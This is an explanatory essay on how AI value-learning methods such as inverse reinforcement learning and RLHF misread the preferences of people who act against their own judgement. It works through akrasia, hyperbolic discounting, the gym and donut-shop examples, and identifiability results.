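# Learning human values from people who act against their own judgement

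## Acting against one's own judgement, and how machines learn from choices

Value learning is the area of artificial intelligence (AI) research that tries to infer what people want, usually from their choices or ratings, so that a machine can act on it. Most of its methods assume that people choose what they want, apart from some mistakes. This is often close enough to the truth, but the assumption causes problems when people choose what they think they should not. A system can then predict their choices very accurately and still serve the wrong preference.

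A woman decides at breakfast not to eat cake after dinner, but most evenings she eats it anyway. She has thought about the decision, she knows what is in the cake, and she has fruit available. Even while eating the cake, she thinks the fruit would have been the better choice, and she would say so if asked.

Her *acted-upon preference*, which economists call her revealed preference, is the ranking of options that best explains her choices. It puts cake above fruit. Her *ideal preference* is the ranking she would stand by under better conditions, such as full information and calm reflection, and it presumably puts fruit first. This definition is provisional because people disagree about which conditions count. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, gives one common answer by asking what people would desire if they were rational and informed. Economists who study biased choice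 have no agreed answer. *Debiasing or regularisation?* separates two readings of "true preference" and describes judging what is good for people whose choices are inconsistent as one of the biggest problems in the field.

Philosophers call what she does *akrasia*, acting against one's own judgement of what is best. Most also call it weakness of will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* starts from Donald Davidson's 1970 definition: someone acts this way if they do something intentionally, believe an alternative is open to them, and judge that, all things considered, the alternative would be better. If her craving were so strong that she could not have taken the fruit, she would be acting under compulsion instead. J. L. Austin gave the example of helping himself to two segments of an ice-cream bombe when each diner was due one. He did not snatch or lose control, and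 he remarked that people often give in to temptation "with calm and even with finesse".

Philosophers have long disputed whether anyone really does this. Socrates denied it. So did the twentieth-century moral philosopher R. M. Hare, who held that if the cake-eater could have taken the fruit and did not, she did not genuinely judge the fruit to be best. Perhaps she only meant that other people would say so. Davidson was certain that akrasia happens, but he also found two principles plausible that seem to rule it out: people intentionally do what they most want to do, if they think themselves free to do it, and they most want what they judge better. He tried to resolve the conflict by treating "all things considered, fruit" as a judgement relative to a set of reasons. A detective can see that all his evidence points to Colonel Mustard and still not conclude that Mustard did it. On this account,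 the cake-eater sees that her reasons favour fruit but never concludes outright that fruit is better.

Many later philosophers think this concedes too much. Michael Bratman's counterexample is Sam, who has drunk most of a bottle of wine the night before an early start. Sam tells a friend that it would be best to abstain but that he is drinking anyway, so he seems to have drawn the flat conclusion. Alfred Mele's simpler explanation is that how strongly people desire something can differ from how highly they rate it, and that they desire rewards that seem close more strongly than their own ratings warrant.

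The dispute matters here because a common assumption in economics leads to the same conclusion as Hare's. The traditional theory of revealed preference, as Ostapiuk (2022) describes it in *Weakness of will. The limitations of revealed preference theory*, treats choices and preferences as the same thing and assumes that people do what is best for them. Under that theory nobody can be weak-willed, so anyone who builds a learning system on it has sided with Hare, probably without meaning to.

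### Slips, ignorance and changes of mind

People choose badly for more ordinary reasons too, and a learning system can cope with most of them. Suppose the woman prefers fruit but reaches for the wrong plate one evening in ten. Over a hundred evenings she will have chosen fruit about ninety times, so the system still ranks her preferences correctly. Something similar can hold for groups. In a 2008 paper excerpted in Healthcare Economist's *revealed preferences* (2008), John Beshears and colleagues point out that when similar people make error-prone decisions, their combined behaviour can reflect what is good for them even though the individual decisions do not.

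Errors caused by ignorance are harder to correct. If she wrongly believes that the cake contains no sugar, that belief biases her towards cake every evening, and averaging over her choices doesn't remove the bias. If somebody tells her about the sugar, her choices change, and the new ones are better evidence of what she values.

A change of mind looks the most like akrasia from outside, because in both cases a person may resolve in the morning not to eat cake and then eat it in the evening. It is akrasia only if eating the cake conflicts with her judgement at the time she eats it. If she has reconsidered over dinner and now thinks a slice would be fine, her evening choice is the up-to-date evidence of her judgement, and a system that held her to the morning's resolution would be mistaken.

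None of this works for akrasia. It biases her choices in the same direction each time, so the errors do not cancel. She already has the information. And she has not reconsidered, so her latest choice is no better a guide than her first. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. They note that a model could predict this person's behaviour well and still fail to identify what the person values.

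### How a machine learns from choices

Researchers usually represent a person's preferences with a *reward function*, a rule that gives each outcome or action a number for how good it is. A *policy* describes what an agent does in every situation. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of economists' and computer scientists' methods, Rawat and Rust (2026) write a policy as a probability for each action in each state. The cake-eater's policy for the after-dinner state might be cake with probability 0.8 and fruit with probability 0.2.

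The *choice model* connects the reward function to the policy. It is the assumed link between what a person wants and what she does, mistakes included. With a reward function and a choice model, one can predict behaviour. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, instead uses a choice model to infer, from behaviour, a reward function that would have produced it. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on these estimates improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

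The answer depends on the choice model, and the standard models assume people choose better than they do. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, point out that inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act approximately optimally, which is a poor fit even for somebody still learning a task.

Chatbots learn from ratings in much the same way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people say which of two outputs they prefer. An algorithm uses these comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives every possible response a score, and further training pushes the chatbot towards responses with high scores. A rating is also a choice, so fitting the reward model requires a choice model that relates what the rater values to which response she picks.

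### The cake in numbers

The usual choice model is *noisy rationality*, also called Boltzmann rationality. Better options are more likely, and errors are random. If $R$ is the reward function, the probability of choosing option $c$ is

$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta R(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta R(c')}}$$

where the sum runs over all the options available. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain the role of $\beta$, the "rationality parameter": at zero the person chooses completely at random, and as it grows without limit she always takes the best option. With two options, dividing one probability by the other and taking logarithms gives

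$$\ln \frac{P(\text{cake})}{P(\text{fruit})} = \beta \, [R(\text{cake}) - R(\text{fruit})]$$

If she takes the cake on 80 evenings out of 100 and $\beta$ is 1, the learned advantage of cake is $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.39.

More data makes this worse, in a sense, because the estimate converges on a number that has the wrong sign for her ideal preference. After 100 evenings the standard error is 0.25, so a 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.9 to 1.9. After 10,000 evenings at the same rate, the interval narrows to 1.34 to 1.44.

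Having the algorithm assume a noisier person does not correct the error. Setting $\beta$ to 0.5 doubles cake's learned advantage to 2.77, setting it to 2 halves it to 0.69, and no positive value makes it negative. Under noisy rationality, the probability of choosing the worse of two options is never more than one half, since even a person with $\beta$ at zero chooses at random. The model therefore cannot represent someone who thinks fruit is better but takes cake four times in five, whatever the noise level. To represent her, it would need errors that lean towards cake, and the record of choices does not show which way errors lean.

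The two-option formula also applies to ratings. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability that a rater prefers one response to another as a logistic function of $\beta$ times the difference in reward. Standard practice fixes $\beta$ for everyone, which treats every departure from the reward function as uniform random noise. A rater who picks a certain kind of answer 80 times in 100, against her own judgement, adds the same 1.39 to its score.

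Simulations suggest that the harm from using a wrong choice model depends on how wrong the model is. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares inference that uses the correct model of a biased person with inference that always assumes noisy rationality, and finds that the damage from the wrong model greatly outweighs any differences between one bias and another. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because she cannot see the other one, and inference that assumes noisy rationality treats her choice as evidence that the nearby reward is nearly as good or better. Fitting $\beta$ to the person helps somewhat, but *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types* (2022) reports that a tuned noise level cannot always capture a systematic bias. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) finds,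 with simulated biases and with real human demonstrations, that small errors in the choice model need not cause large errors in the reward, provided certain conditions hold. The error in the cake case, however, is large enough to reverse the ranking.

### Rankings that flip with time

The most widely used model of temptation is *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a person gives a reward at delay $t$ the weight $1/(1+kt)$, where $k$ sets how steeply she discounts. Evans and colleagues illustrate it with money. If delay is measured in days and $k$ is 1, \$100 today is worth 100 and \$110 tomorrow is worth 110/2, or 55, so she takes the \$100. If both payments come 30 days later, the \$100 is worth 100/31, about 3.23, and the \$110 is worth 110/32, about 3.44, so she would rather wait for the larger sum.

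Only the delay before the payments has changed. If she plans today to wait for the \$110, she keeps preferring it until the \$100 is nine days away, when she values the two equally. After that, she prefers the \$100. An agent who discounts exponentially, by the same percentage for every day of delay, never reverses her preference this way, because she ranks two payments a day apart the same way however far off they are. The breakfast resolution and the after-dinner cake follow the same pattern over hours.

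Ostapiuk lists many other ways economists model self-control. Some models divide the person. In Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin's 1981 model, she consists of a far-sighted planner and a short-sighted doer, and in related models a deliberate system and an impulsive one take turns controlling her. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer instead assume that resisting temptation takes effort, which they subtract from the value of her choice. Suppose she judges the fruit to be worth 5 and the cake 2, but passing up the cake takes 4 in effort. Fruit then nets 1 and cake nets 2, so she eats the cake. With no cake in the house she would get the full 5 from the fruit, so she has a reason not to buy cake.

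These models can all reproduce her behaviour, but none of them quite captures what Davidson described, the clear-eyed akrasia that philosophers have argued about since Aristotle, in which she takes the cake while judging at that very moment that she should not. The discounting agent has one ranking at breakfast and another at dessert, and at each moment it does what it then ranks highest. In the divided models, whichever system is in control gets its own favourite. The woman for whom resisting is a burden chooses the best option available, given that burden. In practice, the difference affects when to ask which is better. At dessert, Davidson's cake-eater will still say "fruit", but a discounting agent will say "cake" and has to be asked at breakfast to say "fruit".

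Richard Holton would say that the models capture something different, closer to what people ordinarily mean by weakness of will. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* he describes a man who accepts all the arguments for giving up meat but goes on eating it. If the man never intended to stop, he is akratic, but Holton doubts that anyone would call him weak-willed. People would call him that if he had repeatedly vowed to stop and kept giving in. For Holton, weakness of will means unreasonably abandoning a *resolution*, an intention that a person forms partly to withstand desires she expects to have later. Someone who resolves to go two days without water just to see what it feels like, and gives in after one, has not been weak, because it is reasonable to abandon such a silly resolution.

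The cake-eater can have one of the two failings without the other. As first described she has both, since she breaks her resolution and still thinks she should have kept it. But suppose her judgement also changes, and by dessert she has persuaded herself that one slice will not matter. Then she is not akratic, but on Holton's account she is still weak-willed. Holton himself links this kind of shift to hyperbolic discounting, in a footnote on smokers whose preferences change when a cigarette is near. So a discounting agent that has made a resolution is a fair model of Holton's weakness of will but only a rough one of akrasia. Ordinary usage may not settle which of the two should be called weakness of will. *What in the world is weakness of will?* reports evidence that people count both acting against one's judgement and breaking a resolution as signs of it, and that neither is enough alone.

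### Which preference should a machine serve?

This matters little if the aim is only to predict what she will do. A baker deciding how many cakes to make needs her acted-upon preference, and 80 evenings in 100 is the right figure to use. It becomes a problem when a system acts on her behalf, for instance by doing her shopping. AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, is mostly about systems that act for people. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists six things that such a system might aim at, with objections to each.

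| Target | What the system does | Main trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she tells it to do | Excessive literalism: King Midas got exactly what he asked for |
| Expressed intentions | What she means by her instructions | Intentions can be irrational, misinformed or harmful |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour shows she prefers | People choose things that harm them |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if rational and informed | Someone has to correct the preferences they observe, and harmful aims can survive the correction |
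| Interest or well-being | What is objectively best for her | It leaves open how to weigh her interests against other people's |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines it | People disagree about which values, and about who should pick them |

A shopping assistant that aims at revealed preferences buys the cake. One that aims at informed preferences probably buys the fruit, unless she has put cake on the list, in which case it also has to decide how to treat her instructions. According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), ordinary inverse reinforcement learning targets revealed preferences, while attempts to remove cognitive biases could count as targeting informed ones.

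Gabriel sees real advantages in revealed preferences. The data are available, a system can respond to them in real time, and welfare economists have studied such preferences for decades. But he doubts that people's choices should settle what a machine ought to do for them, because people make harmful choices out of addiction, severe hyperbolic discounting or ignorance, and those who have had hard lives may have learned to want less than they deserve. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough for robust alignment, but notes that existing systems still rely heavily on what people's clicks suggest they want.

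Ostapiuk reports that many economists resist looking past people's choices to infer what they want, because doing so puts consumers' autonomy in question. This is a serious objection. An assistant that quietly drops the cake from an adult's shopping, based on a theory about what she would want if she were calmer, is overruling her. But the objection concerns how a system may act on her ideal preference and how sure it should be first, and it does not show that the cake is what she wants.

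The choice also determines what counts as success. An algorithm that imitates the cake-eater succeeds if it buys cake four weeks in five. Part of the appeal of learning a reward function instead of copying a policy is that a machine can then pursue a person's goals better than she does, as a navigation system finds a route she would have missed. But a better optimiser of the cake-eater's learned reward function wouldn't help her, because it would treat the 1.39 as her true preference and make sure she always had cake.

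Helping her do better means recovering the ranking that puts fruit first, which is hard for two reasons. First, her behaviour alone, however much of it we record, could fit several ideal preferences unless we add assumptions about which of her choices are mistakes. Second, we need to explain what about her makes the breakfast ranking the one that counts and the dessert ranking the mistake.

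## An unused gym membership

A person joins a gym and never goes. Perhaps she wanted to get fit but gave in to the temptation to stay home every evening, in which case encouragement would help her. Or perhaps she wanted the membership for another reason and never meant to exercise, in which case encouragement would only annoy her. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove that a learner watching her may be unable to tell which is true, even with unlimited data and the right choice model. They use a gym as their main example.

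Ann, the person in the example, starts at the front desk, where she can buy a membership or go home. If she buys, she can exercise or go home. If she exercises, she enjoys the benefits one step later and the episode ends. Buying has a reward of −1, exercising −16, the benefits 30, and going home 0. Ann discounts hyperbolically with $k = 1$, so a reward counts for half its value when it is one step away and a third when it is two steps away.

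At the front desk, the plan to buy and then exercise is worth

$$-1 + \frac{-16}{2} + \frac{30}{3} = 1$$

Going straight home is worth 0, and buying a membership without using it is worth −1, so she prefers to join and exercise. Once she has joined, exercising is worth

$$-16 + \frac{30}{2} = -1$$

and going home is still worth 0. Now she prefers to go home. Moving one step closer has made the effort loom 8 larger, while the benefits have grown by only 5. She has also paid the fee, which no longer counts, but that adds back just 1.

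### Three agents with one reward function

Ann's ranking flips between the desk and the changing room, and what she does depends on how she deals with the flip. Skalse and Abate define three kinds of agent:

- A *resolute* agent makes the best plan at the start and sticks to it. She buys the membership and exercises.
- A *naive* agent makes the best plan afresh at every step and takes its first action, ignoring the possibility that she will not follow the rest. She buys the membership, fully expecting to exercise, and then goes home.
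- A *sophisticated* agent predicts her own later choices and does what is best given those. She can see that she would go home from the changing room, which would make the fee a waste, so she never buys.

All three agents have the same discounting and the same reward function, so they are equally keen to be fit and dislike exercise equally. Valued at the front desk, the resolute agent's course of action is worth 1, the sophisticated agent's 0 and the naive agent's −1. The sophisticated agent knows she wouldn't go, so she saves the fee, but she doesn't get any fitter.

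So a learner has to know which kind of agent it is watching. Suppose it assumes that Ann is sophisticated and then sees her buy a membership and go home. A sophisticated agent would foresee that she will not exercise and would buy only if she liked buying for its own sake, so the learner has to conclude that buying has a positive reward for Ann. In fact Ann is naive, and her reward for buying is −1.

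This complication does not arise under exponential discounting, where the three kinds of agent behave identically. Economists have known since Robert Strotz's work in 1955 that exponential discounting is the only kind under which a person's rankings never reverse as time passes. Under any other rule, "the best policy" is ambiguous, and whoever builds the choice model has to decide how the person deals with these reversals.

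Resolute agents cause a different problem. A resolute agent who faces the earlier choice between \$100 today and \$110 tomorrow without warning takes the \$100, but if she decided a month ago to wait for the \$110, she waits. Her choice in the same situation therefore depends on when she made her plan. A learner that looks only at the current situation would probably treat the difference as noise.

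### What a perfect record leaves open

In the best case for the learner, its model correctly specifies that Ann is naive and discounts by $1/(1+t)$, and it has unlimited observations of her going through the same episode. Her choices are noisy in the same sense as the cake-eater's. With the rationality parameter $\beta$ at 1, she buys a membership on 73 per cent of her visits to the desk, and once she has joined, she exercises 27 per cent of the time.

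The noise helps the learner. If Ann never made random errors, her choices would show only which option looked better to her. Because she does make them, the percentages also show how much better it looked. The learner can work out from the 73 per cent that buying looks better than going home by exactly 1, and from the 27 per cent that exercising looks worse than going home by exactly 1.

But those are the only two numbers it gets, and it has three to find, even if it already knows that going home is worth 0. Write $b$ for the reward of buying, $e$ for exercising and $a$ for the aftermath. The learner knows that

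$$e + \frac{a}{2} = -1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad b + \max\left(0,\ \frac{e}{2} + \frac{a}{3}\right) = 1$$

The maximum is there because a naive agent at the desk assumes she will later do whatever looks better from the desk. For any value of $a$, some $e$ and $b$ satisfy both equations. Setting $a$ to 30 gives Ann's reward function.

Setting $a$ to −2 gives a very different person, Beth. She gets +1 from buying a membership, perhaps because she enjoys belonging to the club. She finds exercise neither pleasant nor unpleasant, but it leaves her with a sore knee, which has a reward of −2.

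| | Ann | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for buying | −1 | +1 |
| Reward for exercising | −16 | 0 |
| Reward for the aftermath | 30 | −2 |
| How buying looks at the desk | −1 + (−8 + 10) = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| How exercising looks to a member | −16 + 15 = −1 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Best course without discounting | Buy and exercise (total 13) | Buy and go home (total 1) |

If both are naive, Beth behaves as Ann does at every step. She buys 73 per cent of the time and exercises 27 per cent of the time, and the two would still match at any other noise level. But only Ann is giving in to temptation when she goes home. Beth goes home because she doesn't want to exercise. At the desk she already prefers joining and going home to joining and exercising (1 against 1/3), and she does not change her mind in the changing room.

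A fitness app designed to serve their preferences with the discounting removed should therefore encourage Ann to exercise and leave Beth alone. Without discounting, exercise is worthwhile for a member whenever $e + a$ is positive, and the first equation makes $e + a$ equal to $a/2 - 1$. So the app should encourage anyone whose $a$ is above 2, but the record doesn't show $a$.

### Potential shaping

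Researchers call this kind of ambiguity *potential shaping*. Two reward functions differ by potential shaping if, in each situation, the values they assign to the available options differ by the same amount for every option. That amount can vary between situations, and the function that gives it is called the "potential". Under noisy rationality, choices depend only on the differences in value between options, so adding the same number to every option's value doesn't affect them. Ann and Beth value their options identically at the desk and in the changing room. Their values differ by 32 in the aftermath, but neither has a choice to make there, so the difference doesn't affect their behaviour.

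Ordinary exponential discounting has the same ambiguity, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains, and richer data do not remove it. In that case one can write the reward functions that produce the same behaviour as

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) - \Phi(s) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]$$

Here $s$ is the current situation, $a$ now stands for an action, $s'$ is the situation that follows, and $\gamma$ is the factor by which one step of delay shrinks a reward. The potential $\Phi$ can be any function of the situation. The new reward function adds $\gamma\Phi(s')$ on the step that leads to $s'$ and subtracts $\Phi(s')$ on the next step. The delay shrinks the subtracted amount to $\gamma\Phi(s')$, so the two cancel.

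Skalse and Abate extend this to other discount rules. For noisy naive and noisy sophisticated agents, they prove that behaviour determines the reward function only up to a suitably adjusted form of potential shaping. The matching reward functions no longer have a simple formula, but one can construct them by working backwards from the last step. Their results cover tasks that end within a fixed number of steps, partly because $1/(1+t)$ shrinks so slowly that an unending stream of equal rewards would have infinite value. There is still no exact description for resolute agents, whose choices can depend on the time as well as the situation.

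Potential shaping is often harmless. If we only want to predict what Ann will do in this gym, or to imitate her, any of the matching reward functions is good enough. If she discounted exponentially and we were happy with her discount rate, the same policy would be best under all of them. But if we think her discounting is the mistake and want to know what she should do without it, we have to apply a different discount rule to the learned reward function. Under that rule, the rewards and penalties added by shaping no longer cancel.

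A second change to Ann's numbers makes this easier to see. Suppose the reward for buying rises by 20, and the rewards for both of her next options, exercising and going home from the changing room, fall by 40. At the desk the 40 is one step away and counts half, so it cancels the 20. In the changing room both options have lost 40, so her choice between them is the same. This time Ann's behaviour stays the same whether she is naive, sophisticated or resolute. Without discounting, however, joining is now worth 20 less than before. Buying and exercising totals −7, buying and going home totals −21, and the best course is to walk past the gym.

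Skalse and Abate use this trick to prove their broadest result, Theorem 9, which holds in practically any environment. It requires that some choice affects the probability of reaching a later situation where the task has not yet ended, as buying a membership does, and that the two discount rules give different weights to a reward one step away. Then, for any true reward function the person might have, another one produces the same behaviour but has a different best policy under the second rule. In Ann's case, a reward one step away has a weight of 1/2 with her own discounting and 1 with none, so the theorem applies.

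Theorem 8 covers discount rules that may agree at one step and differ later. For example, an exponential rule that halves a reward at every step matches Ann's rule at one step, where both give a weight of 1/2, but at two steps it gives 1/4 and hers gives 1/3. The theorem applies if the rules differ at some step the task can reach, but it guarantees only that the problem arises in at least one environment, which Skalse and Abate construct. In that environment, one branch of a fork ends immediately and the other leads down a long corridor with no further choices. If a reward is added to the first branch and a suitably larger one at some point along the corridor, the two cancel under one rule but not under the other.

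Both theorems show that some wrong reward function fits the data as well as the right one, so the learner needs something besides that data to choose between them. They don't imply that the learner will always choose wrongly. A Bayesian learner could start with the belief that exercise is usually good for people, which would favour Ann over Beth. But that belief comes from the designer or from evidence about other people, and Ann's behaviour cannot confirm it.

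A result by Skalse and Abate partly justifies removing the discounting. They prove that if one policy beats another without discounting, a hyperbolic discounter who compares the two from far enough in advance would agree. For Ann, one step before the changing room is far enough, since exercise already looks worth 2 to her there. The undiscounted ranking is therefore one she already holds when the choice is far enough away. This doesn't show that her distant view deserves more authority than her near one, and no theorem about discounting could.

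### Other gyms and other questions

The proofs concern a person's behaviour in one environment, and other environments can reveal more. One could offer a pill that produces the after-effects of exercise without the exercise. Ann would usually take it, because the benefits are worth 15 to her at one step's distance. Beth would usually refuse, because she would get only a sore knee. The pill works as a test because it gives them a choice about the after-effects, which is where their reward functions differ.

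Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 proof that if a learner has data from environments that differ enough in how actions lead to outcomes, the reward function it learns will carry over to new environments, even if the data don't fully determine that function. So "unlimited data" in these results means unlimited data of one kind. However, Skalse and Abate point out that earlier work on identifiability, including a 2021 study that combined several environments, assumes exponential discounting. A learner also has to know that the person's reward function stays the same across environments, and in practice it can't arrange a new environment, such as one with a miracle pill, whenever it needs one.

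An easier method is to ask Ann and Beth at the desk whether they expect to use the gym. Ann, who is naive, says yes, and Beth says no. Their answers are not among the choices covered by the theorems, and people may answer inaccurately or tell the gym's staff what they want to hear. Still, economists have used roughly this method to try to find out why real people pay for gyms they don't use.

### Real gym contracts

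*Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) followed 7,752 members of three New England health clubs over about three years. The clubs swiped members' cards at every visit, so the attendance records are unusually good. At the two more expensive clubs, members could choose a monthly contract, usually for \$70 to \$85, which renewed automatically until they cancelled, or an annual contract at ten times the monthly fee, which expired after a year. Without a contract, they could pay \$12 a visit or \$100 for ten visits.

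Many members chose a contract that was too expensive for how often they went. The 866 people who took a monthly contract without an employer's subsidy went an average of 4.36 times a month in their first six months and paid \$17.27 per visit, when a ten-visit pass would have cost them \$10 per visit. About 80 per cent of them would have saved money with passes. Over a whole membership, monthly members spent an average of \$1,423 and could have made the same number of visits for \$614 less.

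Paying about \$80 a month makes sense only for somebody who expects to go to the gym at least eight times. An economist who assumed that these members knew what they were doing would therefore infer from their contracts that they exercised about twice a week, when in fact they went about once.

DellaVigna and Malmendier also surveyed 48 randomly chosen people in a Californian shopping mall. Those who belonged to a health club or went to one expected to go an average of 9.5 times in the following month, more than twice the 4.17 visits that the New England members actually managed. The two groups were different people on opposite coasts, so the exact gap doesn't mean much, but it is large. When asked to suppose that they would go five times a month, 30 of the 48 people surveyed preferred the ten-visit pass to a \$70 monthly contract. So most of them could pick the cheaper contract when given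 a realistic number of visits.

The monthly members were slow to leave too. Among those who had paid no joining fee, and so could have rejoined cheaply, more than two full months passed on average between the last visit and the end of the contract. The delay cost them an average of \$187, and a fifth of them waited at least four months. People who started on a monthly contract were 17 per cent more likely to be members after 14 months than people who started on an annual one, even though they had paid extra for the freedom to leave at any time.

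### Why people pay and don't go

This looks a lot like Skalse and Abate's naive agent, but DellaVigna and Malmendier consider nine explanations, and some of them would make the members more like Beth.

Convenience is a weak explanation for choosing a membership over passes. People may dislike paying each time or find passes a nuisance, but buying a pass took a few minutes and a simple form, so members would have to value those minutes at over \$70. Convenience also doesn't explain why people overestimate how often they will go.

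Another possibility is that people enjoy being members. A contract might make them feel virtuous or impress their friends, which is more or less Beth's reward function. DellaVigna and Malmendier reply that people with a ten-visit pass also register and get a card to show their friends. An annual contract should feel more virtuous than a monthly one, yet monthly members stayed longer. The forecasts also count against this explanation, since someone like Beth would not expect to go nine or ten times a month. I find these replies fairly convincing for the average member, but they can't rule out that a minority are like Beth.

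Pressure from sales staff could explain the choice of contract and perhaps the delay in leaving it. But one health insurer had told its customers in writing that they could pay \$6 a visit or get a discount on a contract. The 1,566 who took the discounted monthly contract paid \$10.31 a visit, so being well informed didn't stop people from overpaying.

Sophisticated agents are harder to rule out. In the worked example a sophisticated person never joins, but membership in that example does nothing to make exercise easier. A real gym's flat fee makes each extra visit free, so someone who knew her own weakness might deliberately overpay to go more often. DellaVigna and Malmendier test this explanation against the cancellation delays, using a model of *present bias*, in which a person multiplies the value of everything in the future by a factor below 1. Even with a factor as low as 0.5, a sophisticated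 person who rarely went would put off cancelling for less than 15 days on average, but the actual delay was over 60 days.

A naive person with a factor of 0.7 does delay that long in their model. Cancelling takes effort today, and waiting another day costs only about a dollar, so she would rather do it tomorrow. She believes she will, but the next day she reasons the same way.

Some of the delay may have nothing to do with temptation. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) used data from a large payment card network to study months when people's cards were replaced, so that a subscription would lapse unless they actively renewed it. Cancellations were much higher in those months. They estimate that inertia, modelled as either inattention or switching costs, roughly doubles sellers' revenue on average. Forgetting to cancel is therefore common enough to explain part of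 the delay at the gyms, but it cannot explain why members overpaid while they were still going. People who put off cancelling out of naivety would probably look in such data like people with high switching costs, so the explanations are hard to separate.

DellaVigna and Malmendier favour overconfidence as the explanation, but two forms of it fit their findings equally well. People may overestimate their future self-control, as naive agents do, or their future efficiency, meaning how easily they will get through tiresome tasks such as exercising and cancelling contracts. The second form need not involve self-control.

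The difference matters to anyone trying to help. A third woman, Carol, does not discount. She values the benefits of exercise at 30, like Ann, and pays a fee of 1. At the desk she estimates the effort of exercising at 28, so joining looks worth 1. After a long day at work she finds that the effort would really be 31, so exercising looks worth −1 and she goes home. Carol behaves as Ann does, and if someone asks her at the desk whether she will use the gym, she gives the same answer as Ann. But she is right to go home, and her mistake was joining. If we ignore discounting, a reminder that gets a member to exercise leaves Ann better off by 14, but leaves Beth worse off by 2 and Carol worse off by 1.

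## A walk past the donut shop

Ann and Beth leave the same attendance record, so a learner given only the record cannot tell them apart. A person's route through a town can reveal more, because wasted steps are a clue to what she was trying to do. Evans and colleagues built a learner that uses this clue to estimate a person's weakness and preferences together, allowing for the possibility that she discounts hyperbolically. Their work is the strongest case that we can recover what people want by modelling their weakness.

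### The map and the two walkers

The setting is a small grid of streets with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. One branch, D1, is slightly nearer to the starting point than the other, D2. The shortest route to the cafe runs past D2.

A walker sets off along that route, turns aside at D2 and eats a donut. The walk was inefficient whatever she wanted. If she wanted a donut, D1 was closer, and if she wanted the cafe, she was nearly there. But a naive hyperbolic discounter might well walk this way. A sophisticated one might take a longer route to the cafe that avoids D2, as another walker does.

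In the model, each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so a donut can be pleasant at first and regrettable afterwards. Suppose, for illustration, that a donut gives 10 on arrival and −6 a step later, while the cafe gives nothing on arrival and 14 a step later. Without discounting, the donut is worth 4 and the cafe 14. Let D1 be three steps from the start, D2 four, and the cafe six by the direct route or eight by the detour. With $k = 1$, the options look like this:

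| Option | From the start | One step from D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Donut at D1 | 10/4 − 6/5 = 1.3 | |
| Donut at D2 | 10/5 − 6/6 = 1 | 10/2 − 6/3 = 3 |
| Cafe, direct route | 14/8 = 1.75 | 14/5 = 2.8 |
| Cafe, detour | 14/10 = 1.4 | |

The naive walker heads straight for the cafe because 1.75 is the highest value, and then stops at D2 because 3 is more than 2.8. The sophisticated walker knows that the direct route would end at D2, which is worth only 1 to her at the start. Her best remaining option is the detour, at 1.4.

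Evans and colleagues express both kinds of walker in one pair of equations. In the notation used so far, the probability of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ is

$$P(a \mid s, d) \propto e^{\beta\, \mathrm{EU}_{s,d}[a]}$$

where

$$\mathrm{EU}_{s,d}[a] = \frac{R(s,a)}{1+kd} + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{EU}_{s',d+1}[a']\big]$$

Here $d$ is how far ahead the walker is looking, $s'$ is the situation that follows and $a'$ is the action she expects to take there. When she acts, $d$ is zero. The two types differ only in how they predict $a'$. The naive walker predicts it with the delay set to $d+1$, as if her later self would still weigh outcomes by how far they are from the present. The sophisticated walker resets the delay to zero, as her later self will.

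### From the path to the preference

The learner uses these equations to infer the cafe's later reward from the walker's route. Suppose it knows the donut's rewards and $k$, and the walker makes no random errors. If she stops at D2 on the direct route, the cafe's later reward must be above 10.4, or she would have gone straight to D1, and below 15, or she would have walked on past D2. If she takes the detour, it must be between 13 and 15, because above 15 she could have taken the direct route without stopping at D2.

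In practice the learner has none of this information in advance. It describes a possible walker by her rewards, her beliefs about which restaurants are open, her discount rate $k$, her noise level, and her type, which is naive, sophisticated or free of discounting. Its prior spreads probability evenly over a bounded range for each of these. It then goes through a grid of combinations, computes how likely each one makes the observed path, and updates by Bayes' rule.

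For the walk that ends at D2, the learner infers that the walker is either very noisy or naive. If she is naive, she must rate the cafe above the donut, but not by much. If the noodle shop is closed, another possible explanation for the detour is that she was heading there, found it shut and settled for the cafe. The learner assigns a probability to each explanation.

One person eats lunch at the donut shop twice and at the cafe once, taking the long detour on the day she chooses the cafe. From these three lunches, the learner estimates a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the cafe. A learner that does not allow for time inconsistency concludes that she prefers donuts and treats the detour as noise.

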